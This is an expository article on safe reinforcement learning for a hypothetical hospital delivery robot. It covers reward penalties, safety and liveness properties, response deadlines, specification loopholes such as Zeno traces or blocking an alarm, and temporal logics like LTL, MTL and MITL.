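# Forbidden regions and response deadlines in safety-critical reinforcement learning

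## Reinforcement learning, safety-critical systems and the limits of reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a control program, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, produced by a rule that the designer writes. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must also meet certain requirements while they collect reward. Many of these requirements involve time, such as never entering some region or responding to some event within a fixed number of seconds.

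### Basic concepts

The usual mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes an MDP as having a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to hold everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

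An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state or runs out of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs the policy could produce.

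An agent explores by trying actions whose results it has not yet learned. A common method is to pick a random action a fixed fraction of the time, such as one step in ten. A model-free learner improves its policy directly from the rewards it receives, while a model-based learner first estimates how the environment responds to actions and then plans with that estimate.

### Safety-critical systems and two kinds of requirement

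A system is safety-critical when its failure can be catastrophic, for instance by killing or injuring someone. Self-driving cars, medical devices and power plants are typical examples, and researchers have tried reinforcement learning on all three.

Some states are harmful in themselves. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the examples of a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. Other harm occurs when the system reacts too slowly to an event it did not cause, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Routine operation also involves time limits. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, describe robots that must recharge periodically or visit a region within a time window. A safety-critical system therefore usually has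 requirements about places or states as well as response times, and meeting one kind does not ensure that it meets the other.

A hypothetical robot that delivers supplies between hospital wards has both a forbidden region and a response deadline. It decides once a second where to move. It must never enter the MRI room, where the scanner's magnet can pull steel objects through the air. It must also clear the corridor within 5 seconds of an alarm, or about five decisions, so that staff can get a bed through. A camera image of the robot is enough to check the first requirement, but checking the second also requires knowing when the alarm sounded.

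### Putting a penalty in the reward

The obvious approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters the MRI room or misses the deadline, and otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning. This has theoretical support in the "reward hypothesis" from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) concludes from this hypothesis that designers should look for a better reward function before they add a second signal for safety.

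Suppose a delivery by the long route earns the robot 60 and never brings it into the MRI room. A shortcut earns 80 because it saves time, but it brings the robot into the room in 10% of runs. If each run that enters the room loses 100, the shortcut still earns 80 − 0.10 × 100 = 70 on average, so a robot that learns perfectly will take it and enter the room on one delivery in ten. Such gaps in reward arise easily in practice. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach past pillars and every step carries a small penalty, so the learned policy has to trade path length against safety.

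A penalty of 1,000 reverses the order, since the shortcut is then worth −20. Suppose the long route also carries a 7% risk, because it passes another door to the same room. Its value drops to 60 − 70 = −10. Standing still earns 0, so the robot's best option is to deliver nothing.

| Penalty | Shortcut, 10% risk | Long route, no risk | Long route, 7% risk | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
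| 100 | 70 | 60 | 53 | 0 |
| 750 | 5 | 60 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −20 | 60 | −10 | 0 |

With the 7% risk, the long route is the best choice only for penalties between about 667 and 857. If the risk is 8%, no penalty makes the long route best, because it beats the shortcut only above 1,000, and standing still is better than the long route from 750 upwards. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the general problem. A fixed penalty weight can reach only the trade-offs between performance and a requirement that lie on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, so if the wanted trade-off lies elsewhere, no weight will produce it.

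If "never" means never, staying put seems correct for a robot that cannot make its rounds without a 7% chance of entering the MRI room. But the penalty produces this behavior only by accident, since at 800 the same robot would set out with the same risk. The penalty sets a tolerance for risk that nobody wrote down. For a delivery worth 60, the robot will go whenever its chance of entering the room is below 60 divided by the penalty, which is 60% for a penalty of 100 and 6% for a penalty of 1,000. To keep the robot at home for any risk above one in a million, the designer would need a penalty of 60 million.

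In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars, nine of which gave enough information to analyze their reward functions. Under seven of the nine, a drive that goes well until it ends in a crash halfway scores higher than a car that stays parked. They also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Even under the strictest reward function, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States and still score at least as well as staying parked. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, to which road standards hardly apply, and none of these results describe cars now on the road. They do show that a plausible-looking penalty can permit a crash rate far higher than its designers would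 accept if they saw the figure.

A collision penalty can be too high or too low. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) reports both problems in robots that must pass one another in a single-file hallway. With a high penalty, the robot kept so far from obstacles that it would not enter the hallway. With a low one, it chose to collide, because waiting for the others reduced its reward more than colliding did. Knox and colleagues discuss a car that learns to stay parked because its collision penalty is too high. They suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This may get the car moving, but someone still has to decide the true value.

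### When a large penalty is enough

Defenders of the penalty can reasonably reply that the examples above go wrong because the penalty is too small or because every useful route is risky. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty always works if some policy carries no risk.

The argument is short. Take episodes of limited length, no discounting, and a penalty that applies once per run. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them achieves the highest expected return. Each of them either never enters the forbidden room or enters it with some definite probability. Let p be the smallest of these probabilities that is not zero, let R₀ be what the best risk-free policy earns, and let R_max be the most that any policy earns before penalties. Any penalty larger than

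(R_max − R₀) / p

pushes every risky policy below the risk-free one. For the robot with a safe long route, this gives (80 − 60) / 0.10 = 200, which is exactly where the shortcut stops winning.

Thomas and colleagues prove a related result that also covers continuous states, for environments in which each action has a single certain outcome. They allow for states that are not yet violations but from which no action can prevent one, such as a car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop. Suppose that from any such state the violation follows within H steps, and that after a violation the agent receives −C at every step forever. An unsafe action can then earn at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps, followed by the penalty. A safe action can always lead to at least the minimum reward r_min forever. Comparing the two sums gives the condition

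C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

and whenever it holds, the optimal policy takes only safe actions from a safe state. The discount factor makes the required size very sensitive to H. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a danger that shows itself within 10 steps needs a C of about 0.11, while one that takes 500 steps needs about 151.

In many environments no useful policy is free of risk. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, and they ask how large a penalty guarantees such a policy. Their formula multiplies the range of the ordinary rewards by D/C. D is the "diameter", the longest average time that any policy takes to finish an episode. C (a different C from the one above) is the "controllability", which measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. The formula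 therefore gives a larger penalty when episodes can run long or when the choice of policy has little effect on safety. It is more useful for showing what the penalty depends on than for calculating it, since D and C depend on every possible policy. Read literally, it also breaks down whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, because C is then zero.

The guarantee also covers only staying out of the forbidden room. Standing still carries no risk, so the theorem holds even for the robot whose long route carries a 7% risk, but the policy it guarantees never makes the delivery.

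### Guessing the size

Applying the bound (R_max − R₀) / p requires knowing p, the smallest risk that any policy runs, which is close to knowing the answer to the safety question in advance. If the hospital had one more route that earned 80 and led into the MRI room once in 10,000 runs, the required penalty would rise from 200 to 200,000. Choosing an enormous penalty to be sure also has a drawback, because Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slow learning.

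Designers therefore guess at reward values. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes the basic collision penalty as a value set by hand. It also finds that standards such as ISO 26262 contain no definition of safety that a reward function could use. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

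A penalty weight that suits one task is little guide to the best weight for another. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 25 fixed penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10, on each of eight simulated tasks, and the best weight varied strongly between tasks. Lowering the safety cost could also sharply reduce the return. In a task where a simple robot must reach goals among hazards, a weight that held the average safety cost near 25 gave a return of 23.8, while a weight that lowered it to about 8.5 gave a return of only 5.8. Researchers still run such sweeps. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes testing eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find one that reduced violations without clearly lowering the return, but none of them did so in one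 of the test environments.

Ramirez and colleagues, who write about deep learning in general, argue that stating a limit helps accountability because an outsider can check it, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences and that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough in practice. For a requirement that allows no exceptions, they recommend stating the limit, which in reinforcement learning usually means a cap on expected cost.

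### Violations during training

A model-free learner can respond to a penalty only after the robot has entered the room, even if the penalty is exactly the right size. Until then, it has no experience that distinguishes the MRI room from a safe one. This is the main reason Thomas and colleagues prefer a model-based method, which can foresee some violations, although their own algorithm also begins by collecting data with random actions. The method Nangue Tasse and colleagues use to estimate the penalty during learning also learns from violations. Where outcomes are uncertain, the estimate grows each time the agent enters an unsafe state.

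Rare dangers make the problem worse. If a route leads into the room once in 1,000 runs, about 90% of batches of 100 practice runs will contain no entry, and the route will look harmless in those batches however large the penalty is.

In experiments, penalties tend to reduce violations without eliminating them. For the indoor navigation policy in *The One RING* (2024), a small collision penalty cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs with no collision from about 47% to 61%. A larger penalty might have reduced collisions further. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the penalty weights grew automatically during training, but the controller still followed the demand for power and broke its temperature limits at first, and learned to respect them only later. Training in a simulator prevents such violations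 from hurting anyone, provided that the simulator reproduces the risks of the real building. For a robot that keeps learning in the hospital, Yüksel and colleagues conclude that a requirement written into the reward isn't guaranteed to be met in the early stages, so they leave it out of the reward and correct the agent's actions before they take effect.

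## Forbidden regions, open-ended responses and deadlines

Before designers can penalize violations, cap their expected cost or filter a robot's actions to prevent them, they must decide which runs count as violations. The rule "Never enter the MRI room" nearly settles this, but "Clear the corridor within 5 seconds of an alarm" leaves several kinds of run open to dispute. If those runs earn more reward, training can steer the agent toward them.

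### Three requirements

A trace is the sequence of states that one run produces. Deadlines also need clock readings, so a timed trace is a sequence of pairs

(s₀, t₀), (s₁, t₁), (s₂, t₂), …

where sᵢ is the state at observation i and tᵢ is the time of that observation. The robot's state records where it is and whether an alarm has just started. It is convenient to let traces run forever at first and to deal with episodes that stop later on.

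- **Never enter:** at every observation i, the robot is outside the MRI room.
- **Respond eventually:** for every observation i at which an alarm starts, there is an observation j ≥ i at which the corridor is clear.
- **Respond within d:** for every observation i at which an alarm starts, there is an observation j ≥ i at which the corridor is clear and tⱼ ≤ tᵢ + d.

"Clear" means that no part of the robot is in the corridor. The second requirement is open-ended, so a robot that leaves the corridor a week after the alarm satisfies it. The third is bounded response, with d = 5 for the robot. Because j may equal i, a robot that is already in a ward when the alarm starts counts as having responded, even if it drives into the corridor a second later.

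### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties of a program into safety and liveness. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as a process putting a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as the program terminating. Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. A rule never to enter a forbidden region is a safety property, and a requirement to respond eventually is a liveness property.

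The informal wording does not settle whether a deadline is a safety or a liveness property. The requirement that the robot leave the corridor within 5 seconds sounds like liveness, but it can equally be stated as a requirement that 5 seconds must not pass with the robot still there. Alpern and Schneider (1986) use formal definitions that decide such cases in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*. They treat a property P as a set of infinite traces and ask what a finite beginning of a trace, called a prefix, can establish.

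- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a prefix that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation in P.

A robot cannot undo its entry into the MRI room, but it can still answer an alarm that has gone unanswered for an hour. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, explain the difference with an imaginary monitor that watches a trace one observation at a time. If a trace violates a safety property, the monitor can reject it after finitely many observations. The monitor can never reject a trace for violating a liveness property, so no finite test can show that a robot will never respond.

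Many requirements mix the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the conjunction of a safety property S and a liveness property L. S contains the traces whose prefixes can all be extended to traces in P, and L contains the traces in P and all traces outside S.

- S is a safety property, because a trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other trace with that prefix is outside S too.
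- L is a liveness property. A finite trace either has a continuation in P, which is then in L, or has none, in which case all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.
- A trace is in both S and L exactly when it is in P.

If any sequence of positions is possible, the requirement to stay out of the MRI room and answer every alarm eventually has S as "never enter the room" and L as "answer every alarm eventually, or enter the room at some point". The second half of L doesn't change the overall requirement, because S excludes traces that enter the room. A designer would write L as "answer every alarm eventually", which gives the same conjunction with S.

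Separating safety from liveness is useful because they need different proofs. Alpern and Schneider link safety to invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves. They link liveness to well-foundedness arguments, in which some quantity, such as the number of steps left to the exit, keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

### Why a deadline behaves like a forbidden region

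By these definitions, whether a deadline is a safety or a liveness property depends on how the clock can behave. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) argues that bounded response has many characteristics of safety because time keeps moving. Henzinger's earlier *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (1991) gives the full argument.

Without clock readings, the deadline only requires the system to "respond eventually", which is a liveness property. Bounded response is a safety property when the trace includes readings from a clock that never runs backwards and eventually passes every value. A trace that violates the deadline contains an alarm at some time tᵢ and no clear corridor between tᵢ and tᵢ + d. Since the clock eventually passes every value, the trace also contains an observation later than tᵢ + d. Since the clock never runs backwards, any clear corridor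 after that observation comes too late. Every violating trace therefore has a prefix with no acceptable continuation, as the definition of a safety property requires.

The argument needs both assumptions, as the table shows.

| What the clock can do | Can an answer after the deadline still count? | Does every violation show up at a finite point? | Bounded response is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run backwards | Yes, if its clock reading is early enough | No | a liveness property |
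| Stall, but not run backwards | No | No | neither |
| Only advance, past every value | No | Yes | a safety property |

The middle row is the least obvious. Suppose an alarm starts at time 0 and the clock shows 0 at every later observation while the robot stays in the corridor. The robot never answers, so the trace violates the requirement, yet after any finite number of observations the robot could still answer at time 0. Henzinger therefore defines safety *relative to* an assumption, and bounded response is a safety property relative to the assumption that time advances without limit.

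For the delivery robot, the assumption holds automatically because each decision takes a second. Suppose an alarm starts at second 12 while the robot is in the corridor. The robot can still be there at seconds 13 through 16 without breaking the rule. If it is still there at second 17, the violation is final, because it cannot be elsewhere until second 18. (With more frequent observations, the violation would become final as soon as the clock passed 17.) Leaving at second 18 and staying away would not undo the violation, just as leaving the MRI room does not undo the entry. The deadline is in effect another forbidden region, in a space that includes both the robot's position and the time since the oldest unanswered alarm started.

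Henzinger points out that a designer can state the deadline in its natural form, as a response that must come, and still prove it with the methods for safety, which are usually simpler. For the robot, a suitable invariant is that the travel time to the nearest exit never exceeds the time left to answer the oldest pending alarm, or 5 seconds if none is pending. If this condition holds at the start and every step preserves it, the robot meets every deadline.

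### Infinitely many events in a finite time

A clock can also advance at every step without ever reaching the deadline. Suppose the robot could choose how long each action lasts, and after an alarm at time 0 it chose 2.5 seconds, then 1.25, then 0.625, halving the duration each time. After ten actions the clock would be at about 4.995 seconds, and the robot could make infinitely many decisions in the corridor without the clock ever reaching the 5-second deadline. Computer scientists call such traces Zeno traces, after Zeno's paradoxes of motion.

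A mathematical model may allow infinitely many actions in a finite time, which no physical robot can perform. In *The element of surprise in timed games*, de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2003) study games in which two players choose both an action and its timing, and they require that no player can win by keeping time from advancing past some limit. Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to a controller and its environment, where one side might otherwise act at ever shorter intervals so that the other never gets a turn.

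A simulator with finite episodes has a similar weakness if the agent controls how long its actions last. If an episode ends after 1,000 decisions, regardless of simulated time, the robot can use them all before the fifth second. Measuring episodes in seconds removes this weakness. A minimum duration for every action also rules out Zeno traces, although Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, warn that it can complicate the description of some systems. They propose the more general condition that every finite run obeying the specification can be continued, still obeying it, so that time grows without limit.

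### Preventing the alarm

Even when the clock works correctly, the deadline applies only after an alarm. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic, gives the standard example of a rule that every request must lead to a grant, which holds trivially on any trace without a request. Similarly, a robot that parks against the alarm button so that nobody can press it satisfies the deadline.

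Starting the deadline at an event the robot cannot influence is better than requiring an alarm in every run, which would make a night when no alarm was needed count as a violation. For example, "within 5 seconds of a member of staff needing the corridor" still applies if the robot blocks the alarm button, but "within 5 seconds of the alarm sounding" does not. If no sensor can detect that need, the designer can add a separate safety property, such as "never come within a meter of an alarm button or block its signal". The property should not forbid every action that makes alarms rarer, because a robot also prevents some alarms by not knocking over equipment.

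Trivial satisfaction also distorts test results. If an alarm sounds in one run out of 50, a robot that ignores alarms whenever it is in the corridor still satisfies the deadline in at least 98% of runs. Its success rate is zero in runs where an alarm sounds while it is in the corridor, and testers should report that rate separately.

### Clearing the corridor for an instant

Bounded response requires only one observation at which the corridor is clear. The robot can leave at second 3, return at second 4 and block the bed at second 6 without breaking the rule. This behavior may earn the most reward if the robot's deliveries are at the other end of the corridor.

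Stating how long the response must last fixes this. One version reads "at every moment from 5 to 65 seconds after an alarm starts, the corridor is clear". This is still a safety property, because any violation can be detected within 65 seconds of the alarm. A more flexible version requires the robot to leave within 5 seconds of the alarm and the corridor to stay clear for a minute after it leaves. Ouaknine and Worrell give an example of this nested form in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, where a process that requests a lock must acquire it within 2 seconds and release it exactly one second later.

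A hospital might prefer the rule "stay clear until staff give the all-clear". Because the all-clear may never come, the hospital must also decide whether the rule requires it to come eventually. A rule that only requires the robot to wait is still a safety property. Requiring the all-clear as well adds a liveness property that the robot has no power to satisfy.

### A second alarm while the first is pending

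Suppose alarms start at seconds 0 and 3. Under the definition above, their deadlines are seconds 5 and 8, so if the robot leaves at second 4, that one response answers both alarms. The hospital usually wants this for a corridor.

If the deadline is "within 5 seconds of the latest alarm", a second alarm at second 3 cancels the first deadline, and the robot may stay until second 8. If a new alarm sounds every 4 seconds, the robot may stay forever. Changing the wording to "within 5 seconds of *each* alarm" removes the problem. Ouaknine and Worrell use this reading in the automaton for one of their examples, where every triggering event starts a new copy of the clock.

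The opposite mistake is to ignore alarms that start while another is pending. This is harmless when the robot only has to be out of the corridor for a moment, because a response in time for the first alarm is also in time for the second. But under the one-minute rule, the corridor must stay clear until 65 seconds for the first alarm and 68 seconds for the second, so a robot that tracks only the first alarm returns 3 seconds too early.

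Sometimes each request needs its own response, as when two wards each order a delivery. The plain wording lets one delivery satisfy both orders. Numbering the requests and matching each response to its number fixes this. Another option is to rule out overlapping requests. Henzinger and colleagues classify "no second request before the first is granted" as a safety property, but in the hospital it would restrict the staff who place the orders. It can instead serve as an assumption about the robot's surroundings, but the hospital would then have to check that the assumption holds.

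If the robot has to leave only while the alarm is sounding, and the alarm stops and starts again, the deadline depends on how interruptions are counted. Abadi and Lamport distinguish a volatile timer, which restarts after every interruption, from a persistent timer, which adds up the separate periods. If the alarm sounds for 3 seconds at a time with short pauses, a volatile 5-second timer never runs out, while a persistent one runs out 2 seconds into the second burst. Counting from the first sound, whether or not the alarm later stops, avoids this choice and is the strictest of the three readings.

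### Episodes that end before the deadline

Training episodes are finite, so an alarm may start at second 57 of a 60-second episode with its deadline at second 62. If alarms are equally likely at any moment, about 8% of them fall in the last 5 seconds. The definitions above apply to infinite traces, so they don't determine whether these alarms meet the response requirement unless the designer adds a convention.

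*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* uses a logic for finite traces because its episodes end at a fixed horizon. In such a logic, "eventually" means before the trace ends, so an alarm still pending at the end counts as a violation. Alpern and Schneider turn a finished run into an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. A robot in the corridor at the end of the run then never leaves, so the verdict is the same. Under both conventions, an alarm one second before the end counts as a violation even if no robot could have left in time.

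A third convention counts a violation only if it is final by the time the episode ends. The alarm at second 57 has no effect on the result, which is fair when a time limit ends the episode. But the convention creates a loophole when the robot can end the episode itself. If docking ends the episode and the dock is in the corridor, the robot can avoid any deadline by docking while the alarm sounds.

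The wording should therefore count an episode as a violation if the robot ends it with an alarm pending, but let an episode that reaches its time limit continue, without new alarms, until the last deadline has passed. This adds at most 5 seconds for the simple deadline and 65 seconds for the one-minute rule. No extension guarantees a verdict on "respond eventually", because that requirement stays undecided while an alarm is pending. This is a good reason to give even a relaxed response a deadline, perhaps an hour.

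### An exit through the forbidden room

Suppose that, at the far end of the corridor, the robot is 2 seconds from a door into the MRI room and 9 seconds from the nearest other exit. If an alarm starts while the robot is there, the robot must break one of its two rules. The plain wording permits no action and gives neither rule priority. A robot trained with penalties would choose whichever violation carries the smaller penalty.

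Checking the two rules for contradictions does not reveal the problem, because many traces satisfy both, including every trace in which the robot is elsewhere when the alarm sounds. Henzinger describes a stricter check of whether a system that has obeyed the rules so far can always continue to obey all of them. A system that fails it may "paint itself into a corner". But until the alarm sounds, the robot at the far end passes even this check, because the alarm might never sound. The definition of a winning strategy that Geeraerts and colleagues use does reveal the problem, because it requires the controller to succeed whatever its environment does, and the robot at the far end has no strategy that meets this requirement.

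Abadi and Lamport analyze a similar conflict in a message queue that must wait a minimum time before sending each message and must send it before a maximum time. If the maximum is shorter than the minimum, any arriving message leads to a state from which time cannot advance. If the specification also requires time to advance, it allows only runs in which no message arrives. They regard this as an error in the specification, since a deadline for outputs is not meant to forbid inputs. The robot's rules have the same defect, because at the far end the robot can obey them only if no alarm sounds.

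One fix is to rank the rules: "Never enter the MRI room. Clear the corridor within 5 seconds if a route that avoids the MRI room allows it, and otherwise leave by the fastest such route." This settles what the robot should do, but it also gives the robot an incentive to wait at the far end, where the 5-second limit no longer applies. The other fix restricts where the robot can be before the alarm sounds: "Never be in the corridor more than 5 seconds from an exit that avoids the MRI room." This makes the far end a forbidden region too, so the robot can no longer deliver there. If the hospital needs those deliveries, it has to allow 9 seconds at that end of the corridor or open another exit.

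## Writing the requirements in temporal logic

Before a program can check requirements such as "never enter the MRI room" or "clear the corridor within 5 seconds of each alarm", someone has to write them in symbols with fixed meanings. Temporal logic provides such symbols. The several versions in use differ in whether they can express durations, distances and probabilities.

### Linear temporal logic

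*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed temporal logic as a way to reason about programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely, so they have no final result to check. Pnueli's formulas used the temporal operators "always" and "eventually". Later versions added "next" and "until", forming what is now called linear temporal logic (LTL).

LTL starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state. The delivery robot needs three of them: *room* (the robot is in the MRI room), *alarm* (an alarm starts at this observation) and *clear* (no part of the robot is in the corridor). The usual connectives combine propositions into formulas: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". The temporal operators refer to later positions in the trace s₀, s₁, s₂, …

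- **X φ** ("next") holds at position i if φ holds at position i + 1.
- **G φ** ("always") holds at i if φ holds at every position j ≥ i.
- **F φ** ("eventually") holds at i if φ holds at some position j ≥ i.
- **φ U ψ** ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Suppose the robot is in the corridor at positions 0 to 2 and in a ward from position 3 onwards. At position 1, F clear is true, but X clear is false because the robot is still in the corridor at position 2. ¬room U clear is also true at position 1 if the robot stays out of the MRI room until it reaches the ward.

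The room rule is G ¬room. The open-ended response rule is G (alarm → F clear), which has the same form as Pnueli's formula for an operating system that must answer every request. Pnueli sorted requirements by how many moments they relate. The room rule concerns one moment at a time, while the response rule relates two, the alarm and the answer. A rule that two wards must receive their deliveries in the order they asked for them relates four moments, the two requests and the two deliveries.

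Small changes to a formula can change its meaning. Without the parentheses, G alarm → F clear means "if a new alarm starts at every observation, the corridor is eventually clear", so any trace with an observation at which no new alarm starts satisfies it. Operator order also matters, since G F charging requires the robot to return to its charger again and again, whereas F G charging requires it to eventually stay there permanently.

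"Until" has a weak form, φ W ψ, which also holds if φ stays true forever and ψ never becomes true. The requirement "stay clear until staff give the all-clear" can be read either way. The formula clear W allclear only requires the robot to stay clear until the all-clear comes, if it ever does, while clear U allclear also requires the all-clear to come.

### The cost of deadlines in LTL

LTL can express the order of events but has no operator for measuring the time between them. Pnueli left aside whether a response takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, and considered an explicit clock "too gross and powerful" for proving that a response eventually comes.

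Heim and Dimitrova, in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, give an example of a formula that an unsafe controller can satisfy. The formula requires the front door of an office building to be locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and to open eventually after a fire starts. If a fire starts at night, a controller that waits until morning to open the door satisfies the formula.

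When observations come at regular intervals, a designer can count them with "next". For a robot that decides once a second, "clear within 5 seconds" becomes

clear ∨ X clear ∨ XX clear ∨ XXX clear ∨ XXXX clear ∨ XXXXX clear

which contains 15 "next" operators. Nesting them is shorter:

clear ∨ X (clear ∨ X (clear ∨ X (clear ∨ X (clear ∨ X clear))))

This version needs only five. If the robot decides every 0.1 seconds, the same deadline spans 50 steps, and both versions grow.

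| Time step | Steps in 5 seconds | "Next" operators, written out | "Next" operators, nested | Binary digits in the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.1 s | 50 | 1,275 | 50 | 6 |
| 0.001 s | 5,000 | 12,502,500 | 5,000 | 13 |

The formula in the last column is short because its language lets the designer write the deadline as a number. Heim and Dimitrova add operators with such numeric bounds to a fragment of LTL. These operators are only shorthand, since every bounded formula can be rewritten with nested "next" operators, but the rewritten formula can be exponentially longer.

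A program can easily write out 50 nested operators, but a formula that long causes trouble when another program has to process it, for instance to build a controller that satisfies it. Heim and Dimitrova describe an earlier method that accepted deadlines as binary numbers but internally expanded them into nested "next" operators. Their own method keeps each deadline as a countdown timer, and it outperformed existing tools on test problems with large bounds.

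Counting steps also ties the formula to one step length. If an engineer speeds the robot up from one decision a second to ten without changing the formula, the deadline shrinks from 5 seconds to half a second. If some decisions take 1.2 seconds instead of 1, five steps can last 6 seconds, and a late response can satisfy the formula. When step lengths vary unpredictably, no fixed number of "next" operators can express a 5-second deadline.

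### Time intervals

Koymans's metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. F[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at some time between t + a and t + b, and G[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at all times between them. The "until" formula φ U[a,b] ψ requires ψ at some time in the interval and φ until then. An operator without an interval covers all of the future, so Ouaknine and Worrell's *Towards a Theory of Time-Bounded Verification* defines LTL without "next" as the part of MTL in which no operator has a time limit.

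The deadline rule becomes

G (alarm → F[0,5] clear)

and it stays the same whether the robot decides once a second or a thousand times. As before, each alarm has its own deadline, and being clear when the alarm starts counts as a response. A designer who wants the corridor to be clear at some moment after the alarm can exclude the starting point by writing (0,5] instead.

Rules about how long the corridor must stay clear are just as short. "Clear at every moment from 5 to 65 seconds after an alarm" is written as G (alarm → G[5,65] clear). "Leave within 5 seconds and then stay out for a minute" is written as G (alarm → F[0,5] G[0,60] clear).

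MTL has two common readings, which differ over what happens between observations. In the first, a trace is a list of observations with clock times, and G ¬room applies only to those observations. A robot that cuts through a corner of the MRI room between the observations at seconds 3 and 4 therefore satisfies the rule. In the second, continuous reading, a trace assigns a state to every instant, so the shortcut violates the rule. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, uses the continuous reading. Each state lasts for an interval, and the intervals must together cover all of time, which also excludes Zeno traces.

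### Why exact times cause trouble

An MTL interval can be a single point. For example, G (alarm → F[5,5] chime) requires a chime exactly 5 seconds after every alarm. A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it, so checking satisfiability tells a designer whether a set of rules contradicts itself. Alur and colleagues show that such exact timing makes satisfiability undecidable when time is dense (there is always another moment between any two), which means that no program can give the right answer for every formula.

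Exact timing makes satisfiability undecidable because it lets a formula store and update numbers of any size. In dense time, one second can contain any number of events, so the number of events in a second can represent any whole number. A formula can copy that number into the next second by requiring that an event occurs at a given moment if and only if another occurs exactly one second later. Variations on the formula add or subtract one. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, with each second of the trace holding one step of the computation. An algorithm that decided satisfiability could therefore decide whether the program returns to a certain state infinitely often, which no algorithm can do for all programs. The proof needs only one exact operator, "one time unit later".

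Widening the interval prevents exact copying. If the chime may come between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds after the alarm, several alarms can share one chime and extra chimes can occur, so the number of chimes may differ from the number of alarms. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without single-point intervals, and Alur and colleagues prove that its satisfiability problem is decidable. The intervals can be as narrow as the designer likes, such as "between 4.999 and 5.001 seconds".

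MITL can even express some exact times. The formula G[0,5) ¬chime ∧ F[0,5] chime means that the *first* chime comes after exactly 5 seconds, because it forbids a chime before then and requires one by then. MITL cannot express "*some* chime comes after exactly 5 seconds, regardless of any others", which is the kind of statement that copying needs.

In the worst case, deciding whether an MITL formula is satisfiable still takes memory that grows exponentially with the formula's length. The growth is only polynomial if every interval either starts at 0 or has no upper bound. The deadline rule meets this condition, and so does "leave within 5 seconds and then stay out for a minute". The version with G[5,65] does not, but the difference hardly matters for one short formula.

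Designers who need exact times have two other ways to keep the problem decidable. They can measure time in ticks of a digital clock, as the delivery robot does with its one-second decisions. Satisfiability for MTL is decidable over such discrete time, but "exactly 5 ticks" then covers real delays from just over 4 seconds to just under 6. They can also limit the length of the run. Ouaknine and Worrell show that a fixed bound on total duration makes satisfiability for MTL decidable, even with exact times and dense time. They argue that such a bound suits many real systems, including flight control software that restarts after each flight. It also suits training episodes of fixed length.

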